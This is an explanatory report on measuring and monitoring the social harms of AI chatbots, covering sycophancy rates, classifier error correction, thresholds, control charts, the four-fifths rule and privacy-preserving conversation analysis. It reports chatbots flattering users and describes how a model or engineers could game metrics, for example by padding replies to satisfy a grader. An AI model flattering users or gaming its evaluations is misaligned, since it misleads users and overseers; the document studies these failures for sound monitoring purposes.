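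The figure of 9 per cent is less exact than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates from small samples. If the true specificity were 0.93, the corrected rate would be 6.5 per cent, and at 0.97 it would be 11.4 per cent. The method that Lee and colleagues propose for including this uncertainty gives a range of roughly 4 to 13 per cent. Checking a larger sample of acceptable conversations would narrow the range most, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

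If the classifier flagged 4 per cent, less than its false-alarm rate, the formula would give an impossible rate of minus 1.3 per cent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) treats such results as zero, which is sensible but doesn't prove that the problem has gone. Zero flags can be just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a company's AI agents. On one dataset it flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the true rate without people checking.

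Comparing two versions of a chatbot is riskier still, because the classifier may be worse at judging one of them. Suppose the true rate rises to 12 per cent in the next version, but the flattery is subtler and the classifier catches only 60 per cent of it. The classifier then flags 11.6 per cent of replies. With the old error rates, the formula gives 8.8 per cent, so the company wrongly concludes that flattery has fallen slightly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case where reusing error rates this way gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The company should have people check a fresh sample from every version.

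The formula also treats the human graders as right, although they disagree with each other. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a language model's ratings matched people's ratings at least as well as two people's ratings matched each other. This supports using a classifier, but it also means that some of the classifier's "errors" are cases where reasonable people disagree.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

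Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the closest published equivalent to the chatbot company's measurement. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from separate users. A classifier picked out roughly 38,000, or 6 per cent, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an automated grader to check for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

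The grader found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. A company that looked only at the overall rate could easily have concluded that the problem was small.

Anthropic chose to work on relationships even though spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the guidance conversations, and a quarter of those were sycophantic. That is 3 per cent of all guidance conversations, and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Companies need both the rate, which shows how badly the model does on a topic, and the count, which shows where most of the affected conversations are.

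They also need to watch the mix of topics. Imagine that a chatbot flatters users in 9 per cent of relationship conversations and 3 per cent of others, and that each type makes up half of all conversations. The overall rate is 6 per cent. A year later the rates are 11 and 4 per cent, but relationships are now only a fifth of conversations. The overall rate has fallen to 5.4 per cent, although the chatbot flatters users more often in both types of conversation.

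Anthropic warns that its grader may miscategorise conversations, and says that staff checked a small subset by hand. If the grader had the same error rates as the chatbot company's classifier, which is purely an assumption, correcting for them would change Anthropic's 9 per cent to about 5 and its 25 per cent to about 27, so the gap between topics would remain. The chatbot company can't conclude that its chatbot is better by comparing its own 9 per cent for relationships with Anthropic's 25, because the two graders follow different rules.

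OpenAI's October 2025 figures cover users' distress and attachment as well as the model's replies. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to identifying worrying conversations, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and estimated how common such conversations were in ChatGPT.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
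| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

The choice of denominator changes the attachment figure by a factor of five. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends deciding what a figure should describe, such as single responses or a whole population, before choosing an automated judge. For dependence, the natural unit is a person. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people and reported "millions" each week. A weekly figure doesn't show whether these are the same people every week.

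Conditions this rare are very hard to count. If the chatbot company ran its classifier on 100,000 users, of whom 150 were truly attached, it would find 120 of them and wrongly flag almost 5,000 others. The classifier would need a specificity of about 99.9 per cent just to get as many true cases as false alarms. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, concludes that at around one case in a thousand even the corrected count becomes meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases and warns that its estimates may change materially. It did not publish its detector's error rates alongside them, so outsiders can't judge how far off its estimate of 0.15 per cent might be.

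OpenAI also measured how much an update improved ChatGPT's replies to users who showed signs of emotional reliance. In live traffic, it estimated that unsatisfactory replies fell by about 80 per cent compared with the August version. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations found 42 per cent fewer unsatisfactory replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on an automated test, which also used deliberately difficult conversations, rose from 0.507 to 0.976, so failures fell by 95 per cent.

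All three measures improved, which is decent evidence that the replies got better. The improvements differ too much in size for any one of them to represent the overall improvement. Clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 per cent of ratings, so a score of 97.6 per cent mostly shows that the model satisfies OpenAI's grader.

### When a metric becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Jacobs and Wallach describe how schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test when US school districts used test-based scores to decide on resources and teachers' jobs. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it used thumbs-up clicks in training before the 2025 sycophancy failure.

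The chatbot company's new metrics would be easy to exploit, even without dishonesty. An engineer could add "you might also talk to a friend" to every reply, and the operation metric would reach 300 out of 300 while users learned to ignore the sentence. On the flattery test, the chatbot could add a mild criticism to all its praise, naming the flaw but still leaving the user convinced that the plan was brilliant.

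AI training makes this worse, because the model can adapt to whatever the grader rewards. Anthropic trained newer models on invented relationship conversations, with another copy of Claude grading the replies. It then tested them on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Testing on different conversations was a good precaution, but Claude also graded the test, so a kind of flattery that Claude doesn't recognise could have gone undetected in both training and testing. Anthropic also notes that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

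The best protection is a second measure that the people under pressure don't control. At the chatbot company, the test lead could keep 100 conversations that engineers never see, and counsellors could grade some of them. Pairing a metric with one that catches the opposite failure also helps. If the company counts needless criticism as well as flattery, a chatbot that finds fault with everything no longer looks like a success.

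Teams also tend to pick whatever they already have data on, as with the healthcare costs. Settling for the easier measure is often right, but the team should record in the register what it would have measured with unlimited time and money, and what the easier measure misses. For dependence, the ideal study would give the chatbot to a random half of a large group and follow everyone for years. The six-month survey relies on volunteers, and the most isolated users may be the least likely to answer it, so the research lead should report next to the result how many people dropped out.

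### Impacts that people don't want to reduce to numbers

Some people will object to turning lost friendships into a percentage. A number makes it easy to weigh a thousand lonely people against a sales target, as if the two were comparable. It can also make a disagreement about values look like a technical choice.

Jacobs and Wallach give an example of this from the US courts, where software called COMPAS predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists found it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that it was fair because a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that no such system can meet both standards when reoffending rates differ between the groups. The dispute was about which kind of unfairness matters more, although it looked mathematical, and defendants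 and their families had little chance of joining in. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that people should debate values openly as values, and shouldn't use a measurement if its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold.

This is a good argument against letting a metric settle what matters. It is a weaker argument against having a rule for action, because a rule doesn't need a rate. The chatbot company could add this one to its register:

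> Each month, two counsellors read the complaints about dependence and the conversations users have agreed to share. If both conclude the chatbot discouraged someone from turning to another person, the head of product changes the chatbot within five working days or explains in writing to the head of risk why not.

Although the finding is a judgement about what happened to one person, it leads to a specific action with an owner and a deadline. It can also pick up harm that nobody thought to count. But it doesn't show how common the problem is, so the company still needs the survey. Two other counsellors might also have read the same conversation differently, so the company can keep the counsellors' written reasons. The head of product then has to answer those reasons rather than dismiss the verdict as subjective.

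Some measurements are also too intrusive to justify. The company could probably estimate dependence better by scanning every private conversation for signs of loneliness, but users who discovered this might reasonably stop confiding in anyone. The research lead proposes asking volunteers instead, and accepts a smaller and less representative sample.

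## Setting thresholds that lead to action

The head of product and the head of risk must agree by 24 February on a threshold for dependence. The company also needs a threshold for flattery in real relationship-advice conversations, where it estimates the rate at 9 per cent. Without thresholds, people would argue about whether each new figure is bad enough to act on, often in the week of a launch.

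*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists baselines and thresholds among the things practitioners still lack. It draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements.

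### Where a threshold can come from

If the law sets a numerical threshold, an organisation can't choose a laxer one, and outsiders can compare organisations against it. But laws about AI's social effects rarely set one. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a public employment agency in Barcelona using an American limit on unequal selection rates, because EU and Spanish law set no numerical limit.

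A baseline is usually easier to find than an absolute limit. If flattery rises from 9 per cent in the trial to 12 per cent in June, something has probably changed, even if nobody knows what rate would be acceptable. But using a baseline assumes that the starting point was good enough. The baseline can also drift if it is reset with each release. If each version only has to come within one percentage point of the last, 12 releases could take the rate from 9 to 21 per cent without any version failing the check. The company should therefore compare every version with the same fixed baseline.

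When a system replaces an existing process, the old process is a natural comparison. The water company could measure how often its call-centre staff arrange payment plans for callers with speech impairments, and require the phone bot to do at least as well. It has to collect those figures before the bot takes over. The comparison is harder for the chatbot, which replaces a mixture of friends, web searches and no help. Matching the old process may also not be enough, because that process may have been bad, and because a CV-screening tool applies the same prejudice to every applicant, while a hundred recruiters have different ones.

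The company can also start from the harm it is prepared to tolerate. It guessed that 20,000 users a year lose $200 each by following flattering advice. Suppose the number of losses is proportional to the failure rate on the release test, which was 9 per cent for the previous version. A limit of 5 per cent then means accepting about 11,000 losses a year, or $2.2 million in total. The board and the people affected can debate those figures more easily than a bare percentage. The calculation rests on guesses, though, and the company that earns the money is deciding how much harm its users should put up with. Still, tolerable harm seems the best basis for setting the limit, with the baseline as a way to notice change.

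### How large a sample the company needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in flattery from 9 to 11 per cent of conversations. In a sample of 200, that is an increase from 18 cases to 22, and chance alone often changes the count by four.

Statisticians usually design such a test to meet two requirements. If nothing has changed, it should raise a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, counting apparent rises and falls together (a two-sided test). If the rate really has risen to 11 per cent, the test should detect it 80 per cent of the time, which is its power. These requirements give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the sample size, n, where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one:

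n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

= (1.96 × 0.286 + 0.84 × 0.313)² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,700 conversations

That assumes every label is right. With the company's imperfect classifier, true rates of 9 and 11 per cent show up as flagged rates of 11.75 and 13.25 per cent. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, and the false alarms add noise:

n = (1.96 × 0.322 + 0.84 × 0.339)² ÷ 0.015² ≈ 3,700 conversations

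Both figures are valid only if the 9 per cent baseline is exact, but the company estimated it from a sample. To compare two versions of the chatbot using a separate sample from each, the company would need about 3,500 conversations per version with perfect labels, or 7,600 with the classifier.

The release test is much smaller, with 400 conversations and a limit of 20 failures, or 5 per cent. A version with a true failure rate of 6 per cent would pass nearly one time in four, and a version at 4 per cent would fail about one time in eight. With 1,600 conversations and a limit of 80 failures, the 6 per cent version would pass only about one time in 20.

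A threshold for dependence is harder to set. The company has accepted that about 1,000 of its 40,000 daily users may lose touch with friends each year. If this happens at a steady pace, about 500 of them, or 1.25 per cent, will have done so by the six-month survey. If 10 per cent of similar people without the chatbot lose half their confidants in that time anyway, the survey would need about 9,500 people in each group to distinguish 11.25 per cent from 10. With 700 in each, it could reliably detect only a gap of 5 points, equivalent to 2,000 users, which is four times the 500 the company accepted for those six months.

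The head of product and the head of risk therefore enter two thresholds in the register. A release is delayed if the chatbot suggests turning to another person in fewer than 285 of the 300 test conversations. The daily time limit takes effect if heavy users score at least 5 points worse than the comparison group in the August survey. They also note that a smaller gap would not show that the harm is within the accepted number.

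### Warning and stop levels

In the weekly check after release, a single low threshold for flattery would lead the company to keep withdrawing versions because of chance variation, while a single high one would mean it learned about problems late. Using two levels solves most of this. Reaching the warning level leads to a small investigation, and reaching the stop level leads to an action that protects users immediately.

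Each week the classifier checks 2,000 relationship-advice conversations from users who have agreed to share them. At the baseline, it should flag about 235, or 11.75 per cent. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is √(0.1175 × 0.8825 ÷ 2,000), or 0.72 percentage points. Staff plot each result on a control chart, a tool the statistician Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s for factory checks, and look for a cause when a point falls more than three standard errors from the baseline. Here the upper limit is 11.75 + 3 × 0.72, or about 13.9 per cent flagged, which is a true rate of 11.9 per cent after correction for the classifier's errors.

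| Level | Flags in 2,000 conversations | Corrected rate | Action agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (two standard errors) | 264 or more | 10.9 per cent | Graders read every flagged conversation within three working days, and no new version goes out until they finish |
| Stop (three standard errors) | 279 or more | 11.9 per cent | The head of model behaviour restores the last version that met the baseline within 24 hours |

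The graders are needed because the classifier, rather than the chatbot, may have changed. If the classifier's specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.93, it would flag about 271 conversations even if flattery had not increased. At the baseline, about 61 per cent of flagged conversations are actually sycophantic. That share would fall to about 53 per cent with that drop in specificity, but would rise to about 66 per cent if true flattery had reached 11 per cent.

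These limits show when the rate has probably changed, not how much flattery the company should tolerate. With 2,000 conversations a week and a true rate of 11 per cent, the measured rate would cross the stop level only about one week in five. The company would wait five weeks on average for that to happen, and about two weeks for the measured rate to cross the warning level. If the company decided that even 10 per cent was intolerable, it would need about 16,600 conversations a week to set the three-standard-error limit at 10 per cent.

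### The cost of false alarms

For a single metric, chance alone pushes a result above the three-standard-error limit about 0.135 per cent of the time, or about once in 14 years of weekly checks. If the company tracks 50 metrics, it makes 2,600 checks a year and can expect 3 or 4 false alarms. With a limit of two standard errors, the chance per check is about 2.3 per cent, and the company can expect about 59 false alarms a year.

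If each false alarm takes one person a day to investigate, 59 of them use up about a quarter of that person's working year. The larger problem is probably that staff get used to false alarms and dismiss a real one. The company could reduce the number by requiring two warnings in a row before anyone investigates. This would leave one or two false alarms a year across all 50 metrics, but would delay the response to a real problem by at least a week. The company could also drop metrics that nobody would act on.

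All these figures assume that weeks differ only by chance. But people may ask different questions after Valentine's Day or during school holidays, and the formula would then set the limits too close to the baseline. Once the company has several months of results, it can base the limits on how much the weekly figures have varied.

### Slow drift and repeated tests

A control chart tests each week separately, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting rise. The cumulative sum method, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses until their total is hard to dismiss as chance.

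The company expects 235 flags a week and allows for 8 more, about half the increase it would see if true flattery rose to 10 per cent. Each week it subtracts the sum, 243, from the number of flags and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. A total above 65 counts as a warning.

| Week | Flags | Flags minus 243 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
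| 1 | 240 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 251 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 246 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 257 | 14 | 25 |
| 5 | 249 | 6 | 31 |
| 6 | 260 | 17 | 48 |
| 7 | 255 | 12 | 60 |
| 8 | 262 | 19 | 79 |

No single week reaches even the warning level of 264, but the running total passes 65 in week 8. With these settings, the method would detect a lasting rise to 10 per cent in about ten weeks on average, while the three-standard-error limit would take about eight months. Each gives roughly one false alarm per metric every 15 years. However, an alarm from the running total doesn't show when the problem began or which update caused it.

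Staff can also create false alarms by repeatedly testing data as it accumulates. Suppose they test all the data so far at the 5 per cent level after each of ten equal batches, and stop at the first significant result. Even if nothing has changed, they have about a 19 per cent chance of getting one. They can keep that chance near 5 per cent by deciding beforehand how many tests to run and using the same stricter cut-off for each. For ten tests, the cut-off is about 1 per cent.

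Rerunning a failed release test can also hide problems. If the team tests the version with a true failure rate of 6 per cent up to three times, using new conversations each time, it has a more than even chance of passing at least once. The company should either allow a retest only after changing the chatbot, or combine the new results with the old ones.

### Harms too rare to appear in a sample

Some of the worst impacts may never turn up in a weekly sample. Suppose staff read 10,000 conversations and find none in which the chatbot agrees that a user should stop vital medication. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.03 per cent, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of conversations checked.

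A rate of 0.03 per cent is 300 cases in a million, so if the chatbot has a million conversations a day, a clean sample of 10,000 is compatible with up to 300 such replies daily. If readers catch only 80 per cent of cases, the limit rises to about 375.

The company can learn more by reviewing the conversations where the harm could occur. Suppose one conversation in 100 mentions stopping a medicine. If staff read 10,000 of those and find no dangerous reply, the limit is 0.03 per cent of such conversations, or 3 in a million of all conversations. This works only if the search finds nearly all the relevant conversations, including those where the user never names the drug.

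The company expects about ten deaths or permanent injuries a year from this cause. At a million conversations a day, to show that the rate was lower, staff would have to check about 110 million conversations without finding a single such death or injury. A percentage threshold is therefore useless here. A better rule is that after one confirmed case of the chatbot supporting such a decision, whether or not anyone was hurt, the chatbot stops discussing changes to prescribed drugs until the owner has found the cause.

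### Ratios between groups and the four-fifths rule

Thresholds for fairness often compare two groups. If a CV-screening tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 cut-off in the American four-fifths rule.

The ratio is less certain in a small sample. If the tool selects 15 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.29, so the tool might favour men heavily or favour women. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval is 0.66 to 0.85, which is good evidence that men do better, though the true ratio could still be above 0.8. The top of the interval would fall below 0.8 only with about 3,500 people in each group. A fair process can also fail the rule when groups are small. If a tool gives everyone a 40 per cent chance and each group has 50 applicants, the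 ratio of the lower rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 about one time in three.

Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, traces the rule to a panel of 32 professionals that advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. The state published it in guidelines the following year, and four federal agencies adopted it in 1978. Under the federal version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), agencies "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and agencies can then consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.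 An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can still defend it by showing that it is a valid way to choose staff.

Computer scientists dropped most of these qualifications when they adopted the rule. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how a rough guide for certain agencies and employment decisions became a mathematical definition of discrimination for any decision. The definition also uses the majority group for comparison instead of the group with the highest rate, so it can miss cases where a minority does best. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a legal finding.

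Software spread the simplified version. Six of the seven fairness tools that Watkins and colleagues examined suggested the 80 per cent cut-off. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as the rate of false positives. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no cut-off, but a data scientist who looked for one there took 80 per cent from another tool. The habit has lasted, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States.

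Outside hiring, the ratio can be badly misleading. Suppose the water company's phone bot arranges payment plans for 90 per cent of callers with speech impairments and 99 per cent of other callers. The ratio is 0.91, which passes comfortably. But the bot fails 10 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, so callers with speech impairments are ten times as likely to go without a plan.

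The Barcelona audit shows how to use the cut-off more carefully. Galdón-Clavell treated 0.8 as a benchmark, not a legal verdict, and reported significance tests and sample sizes with the ratios. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates was below 0.8 for jobs with mid-range salaries (0.786) and for full-time jobs (0.758). For the best-paid jobs it was 0.829, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

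The ratio for non-binary candidates was 0.295, based on 285 records. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so the 285 may represent far fewer people, and the audit rightly calls this result indicative. The chatbot company has a similar problem if one user supplies 40 of its 2,000 conversations. It can avoid this by sampling one conversation per user.

In the United States the rule may soon lose its official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues, among other things, that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, planned to finish withdrawing the guidelines in November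 2026, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal Title VII, which still covers practices with unequal effects.

An employer with a CV-screening tool can still use a ratio of 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a warning level, as long as it publishes both rates and the number of people alongside it. It shouldn't use 0.8 as a pass mark. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied and the tool selected 33 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men, the ratio would be 0.825 and the tool would pass, but 70 more women would have been shortlisted at the men's rate.

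## Monitoring after release and acting on what it shows

The hypothetical company released its chatbot on 1 March, with an owner, a metric and a threshold for both flattery and dependence. It now has to collect the figures, notice when they show a problem and act on it. Many organisations find this difficult. In their NIST report of March 2026, Rao and colleagues sorted the papers they reviewed and the comments from their three workshops into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

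| Kind of monitoring | Question | What the chatbot company could track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Factual errors in replies |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Slow or failed replies |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Flattery in relationship advice |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to get around its restrictions |
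| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Whether it deletes old conversations on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Whether heavy users lose touch with friends |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

Participants in a study by Rao and colleagues said it is often unclear what to monitor. Even with a clear target, an organisation may lack "ground truth", the correct answers to compare the system's output with, because these can be late, expensive or nonexistent. Logs may be scattered across many machines. Thorough monitoring is expensive, so some organisations may avoid it. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The lack of a plan is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because a company can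 write one before it has any data. The study collected opinions and did not test which methods work.

### What each source of data misses

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | How often people use the system, and when | What they discussed and how it affected them |
| Automated analysis of conversations | Patterns in requests and replies | Rare cases, and what users did afterwards |
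| Complaints | Problems nobody expected, in users' own words | Harm that users don't notice, or enjoy |
| Incident reports | Serious cases in detail, including other companies' | Small harms spread across many people |
| Surveys | How users say they feel and behave | People who don't answer or who misjudge themselves |
| Field studies | What happens to people over weeks or months | The effects of last week's update |
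| Audits by outsiders | Problems that staff overlooked or played down | Changes between audits, and data the company withholds |

Complaints can reveal a fault before a company's own tests do. In August 2025 users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that staff at first couldn't distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. They opened an investigation late in the month and found three bugs that their evaluations had missed.

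It happened again in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made the tool worse, and Anthropic took 34, 15 and 4 days to reverse or fix them. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that some users told the company they felt "gaslit" by its response.

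Those users could see that the tool was failing them, but people flattered by a chatbot may be delighted with it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Distortion of beliefs was the most common kind, with severe cases in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In separate data from users who had sent feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

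Transcripts are incomplete too. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found that 22 per cent of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. But Anthropic could not determine whom people would have asked if Claude hadn't existed, which is what the chatbot company most wants to know about dependence.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined classifiers run on more than 3 million conversations, 4,076 survey responses and a 28-day randomised trial with 981 people. The classifiers could process many conversations but couldn't show how people felt. The survey asked people directly, but it appeared only on the website, while the voice feature under study had started on phones. The trial could compare randomly assigned versions of the chatbot,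 but 28 days is a short time for studying a person's relationship with it.

Both the trial and the platform data linked very heavy use to signs of dependence, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average across all users would have hidden these patterns, so the chatbot company should report metrics for its heaviest users separately.

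### Privacy and detail

Staff could learn a lot about flattery by reading everyone's conversations, but few users would accept that. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without anyone reading them. It works like this:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
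2. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.
5. The tool arranges the rest by topic, so that staff can start with broad subjects and look more closely at any of them.

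In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the known categories with 94 per cent accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio doesn't require staff to decide in advance what to look for, so Anthropic used it to search for unexpected problems after releasing a model that could operate a computer.

The minimum group size protects users' privacy, but it also hides rare harms. If ten of the chatbot's users a year die or suffer permanent damage after bad medication advice, they will never form a large enough group to appear in the results. Users get less privacy when Anthropic runs the same tool for safety investigations. It doesn't apply the minimum size or the final privacy check in those cases, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

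Errors are hard to catch when nobody reads the conversations. In 2026, Anthropic used the tool, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights, to run studies for three outside research groups. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns particularly against asking the model to name a problem in every conversation without letting it answer "none". For example, if the chatbot company asked "How did the chatbot flatter this user?", the model would report flattery even in conversations that had none.

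Researchers disagree about how well Clio protects users' privacy. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results that Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that a local copy of Clio could leak private details despite its layers of protection, and they don't accept that the Imperial audit settles the question.

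*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers a firmer guarantee called differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. Google has since used the method to study how people create and edit images with AI (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026). Because of this limit, the method cannot reveal harm to a single person.

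The chatbot company could use grouped results for routine monitoring and let graders read only conversations that users have agreed to share. If it suspects serious harm, two named people could together open a single conversation, with a record of who did so and why. Without an exception like this, privacy rules can make a fault last longer. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules kept engineers from seeing problematic conversations that they needed to reproduce bugs.

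### How often to check

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A company can get a rough answer by estimating how much harm would build up before anyone acted, which is the harm per day multiplied by the number of days until the response, including the wait for the next check.

The chatbot company guessed that flattering advice costs users $4 million a year, or about $11,000 a day. If an update raised flattery by half and losses rose in proportion, users would lose another $5,500 a day. If the company checked only quarterly, this could go on for 90 days and cost users about $500,000. Checking weekly would keep the loss under $40,000, plus whatever users lost while the company responded.

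The company can count heavy users every week, because that number can change quickly. It can survey them every six months, because dependence develops over months and a weekly survey would mostly annoy people. Even one medication case is serious, so staff read any complaint that mentions a medicine on the day it arrives.

The timing should also depend on how fast the system changes. After an update, the company could check 2,000 conversations from the first day instead of spreading the checks over a week, and find the same rise six days earlier. It could also release the update to a few users first. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely.

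### When to reopen the assessment

Some changes can make the impact statements themselves out of date. In their final draft, ISO/IEC recommend considering a new assessment when there is a change in:

- what the system is for or who uses it, for example if schools adopt the chatbot
- what customers expect
- the system's data, type, complexity or performance
- the environment in which it operates, such as a bank's app
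- the laws, contracts or internal policies that apply
- the people and organisations with an interest in it
- the places and sectors in which the organisation works, or expects to work

The draft calls for reassessment before the change, which works for a planned change such as giving the chatbot a memory. But the company can't delay a new court ruling or a sudden influx of teenagers until it has reassessed, so someone there has to watch for such events and have a deadline for reassessing, such as ten working days.

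If the company took the list literally, it might have to repeat the whole assessment whenever someone edited an instruction. Instead, the owner could write a sentence on whether the change might affect each impact statement, and reassess only the statements where the answer is "yes" or "don't know".

### What to do when a figure passes its limit

The company agrees on this order before the first alarm:

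1. Confirm the signal. Staff check that the data are complete and the classifier is unchanged, then read a sample of conversations. They have a time limit, so that doubts can't delay the response indefinitely.
2. Contain the problem by restoring an earlier version, switching off a feature or restricting who can use it.
3. Find the cause by changing one thing at a time.
4. Decide whether to fix the new version, keep the old one or withdraw the feature, and record the reason.
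5. Repair the harm as far as possible, by telling the people affected, correcting bad advice and paying compensation where the company owes it.
6. Update the register with what happened and why the existing controls missed it.

Containing a problem before finding its cause sometimes means undoing a harmless change. In September 2025, Anthropic reversed suspect code on Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the bug on that model. An unnecessary rollback usually leaves the company without an improvement for a few days, while waiting to roll back harms users. The main exception is when the earlier version has a serious fault of its own, such as a security hole.

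Stopping the system should require less permission than restarting it. At the chatbot company, the engineer on duty can block a topic within an hour of a confirmed case of dangerous medication advice, day or night. The head of model behaviour, or a named deputy, can restore an earlier version within 24 hours, about as long as OpenAI took to roll back GPT-4o in 2025. The chief executive can take the whole chatbot offline, and if nobody can reach the chief executive within two hours, the head of risk can do it. The owner needs the head of risk's agreement to restart anything. The bank can switch off the chatbot in its own app without asking the company.

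### The chatbot's first alarm

Early one Monday in June, the company releases a new model that passed the release test with 15 failures out of 400. At 9 am the following Monday, the weekly check shows 318 flags in 2,000 relationship-advice conversations. The stop level is 279 flags, so the head of model behaviour has until 9 am on Tuesday to restore the previous version.

The test lead confirms that the sample is complete and that nobody has changed the classifier. At 10.30 am the head of product suggests that the update may not have caused the rise. A popular video has recommended the chatbot to people going through a break-up, and break-ups made up 30 per cent of the week's sample, up from the usual 20 per cent. The chatbot has always flattered people more about break-ups, so the overall rate would have risen even without the update.

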